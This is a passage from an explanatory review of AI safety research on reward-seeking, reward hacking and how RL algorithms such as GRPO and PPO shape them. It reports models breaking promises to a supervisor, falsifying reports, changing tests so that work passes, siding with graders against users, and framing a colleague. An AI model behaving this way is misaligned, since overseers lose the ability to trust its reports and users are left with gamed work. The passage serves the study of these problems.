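A model can also do the right thing because it expects a reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly, from reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score through actions its designers didn't intend. A model that decides not to fake a test result because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it. Its behaviour is good, but it may change when nobody is checking.

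*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this tendency. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They changed what models believed about their graders and checked whether the models behaved differently. Asking a model about its motives doesn't work well, because it may recognise the question as a test.

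The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while company leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences. The researchers measured reward-seeking as the difference in how often the two copies behaved in a given way.

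In the main honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish the task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
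|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it learned anything new about the grader. The model's behaviour therefore changed most when it came to believe that the grader would reward honesty, and it became more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

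The researchers also used harmless differences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four points in the same run. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so it is unlikely that the late version had simply become better at learning from documents. But the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests.

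Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks that they could pass by changing the tests. When a preference between two ways of building a list in code was quoted, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues don't name the training algorithm. They describe it only as reinforcement learning, with verifiable rewards for Redwood's models. They suspect that training on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, because working out what the grader will reward is a good strategy under almost any reward. If so, PPO should produce reward-seeking too, since its critic predicts the score and doesn't train the policy to pursue anything else.

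*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose training algorithm is known, and did not find the effect. It tested versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, a stage for which Ai2 used a modified GRPO, so GRPO doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking. However, this was a small project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model may only mean that the documents didn't work. Olmo 3 and o3 also differ in far more than their training algorithm.

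The variety of the training tasks may matter more than the algorithm. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies, including reward-seeking, that work across many tasks.

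Suppose, for example, that training reinforces 1,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over 10 tasks that each have their own trick. Each trick gets reinforced 100 times. With 100 tasks, each trick gets reinforced only 10 times, but a habit of asking what the grader wants could contribute to all 1,000 successes in both cases. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that enough variety in tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

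This pressure doesn't depend on whether the baseline comes from a critic or a group average. GRPO could still add to it indirectly by making it cheaper to train on many tasks, but budgets are growing so fast that developers would probably have expanded the range of tasks anyway.

### Using GRPO to teach better behaviour

The same algorithm can make a model safer when the reward favours safe behaviour. OpenAI showed in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic situations could teach traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and that the improvement carried over to other alignment tests. OpenAI didn't publish the training tasks, but *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with open tasks and GRPO.

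GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, was trained for 100 steps with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, 51,200 answers in total. It improved on the trained traits in subjects it hadn't seen in training, and on separate alignment tests. It also became harder to corrupt with prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. Results were much weaker on two newer models, perhaps because the training data were not good enough to improve them or they had less room for improvement.

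GRPO can therefore reinforce cheating in one experiment and truthfulness in another. This is good evidence that the reward matters a lot, but it doesn't show that the algorithm has no effect.

### Comparing the algorithms directly

Comparisons of DPO and PPO by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues suggest that the data often determine which model is safer. The experiments on cheating did not compare PPO with GRPO. Golechha and colleagues used only DAPO, and the algorithms behind the Anthropic and o3 results are unknown. A fair test would train the same model with each algorithm on the same exploitable tasks, then repeat the training with the loopholes closed.

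It would also need several runs of each. The two Olmo 3 7B runs used the same training method with different random seeds, but one model framed a colleague in 65% of tests and the other in 39%. With only one run per algorithm, a 26-point difference could easily be due to chance.
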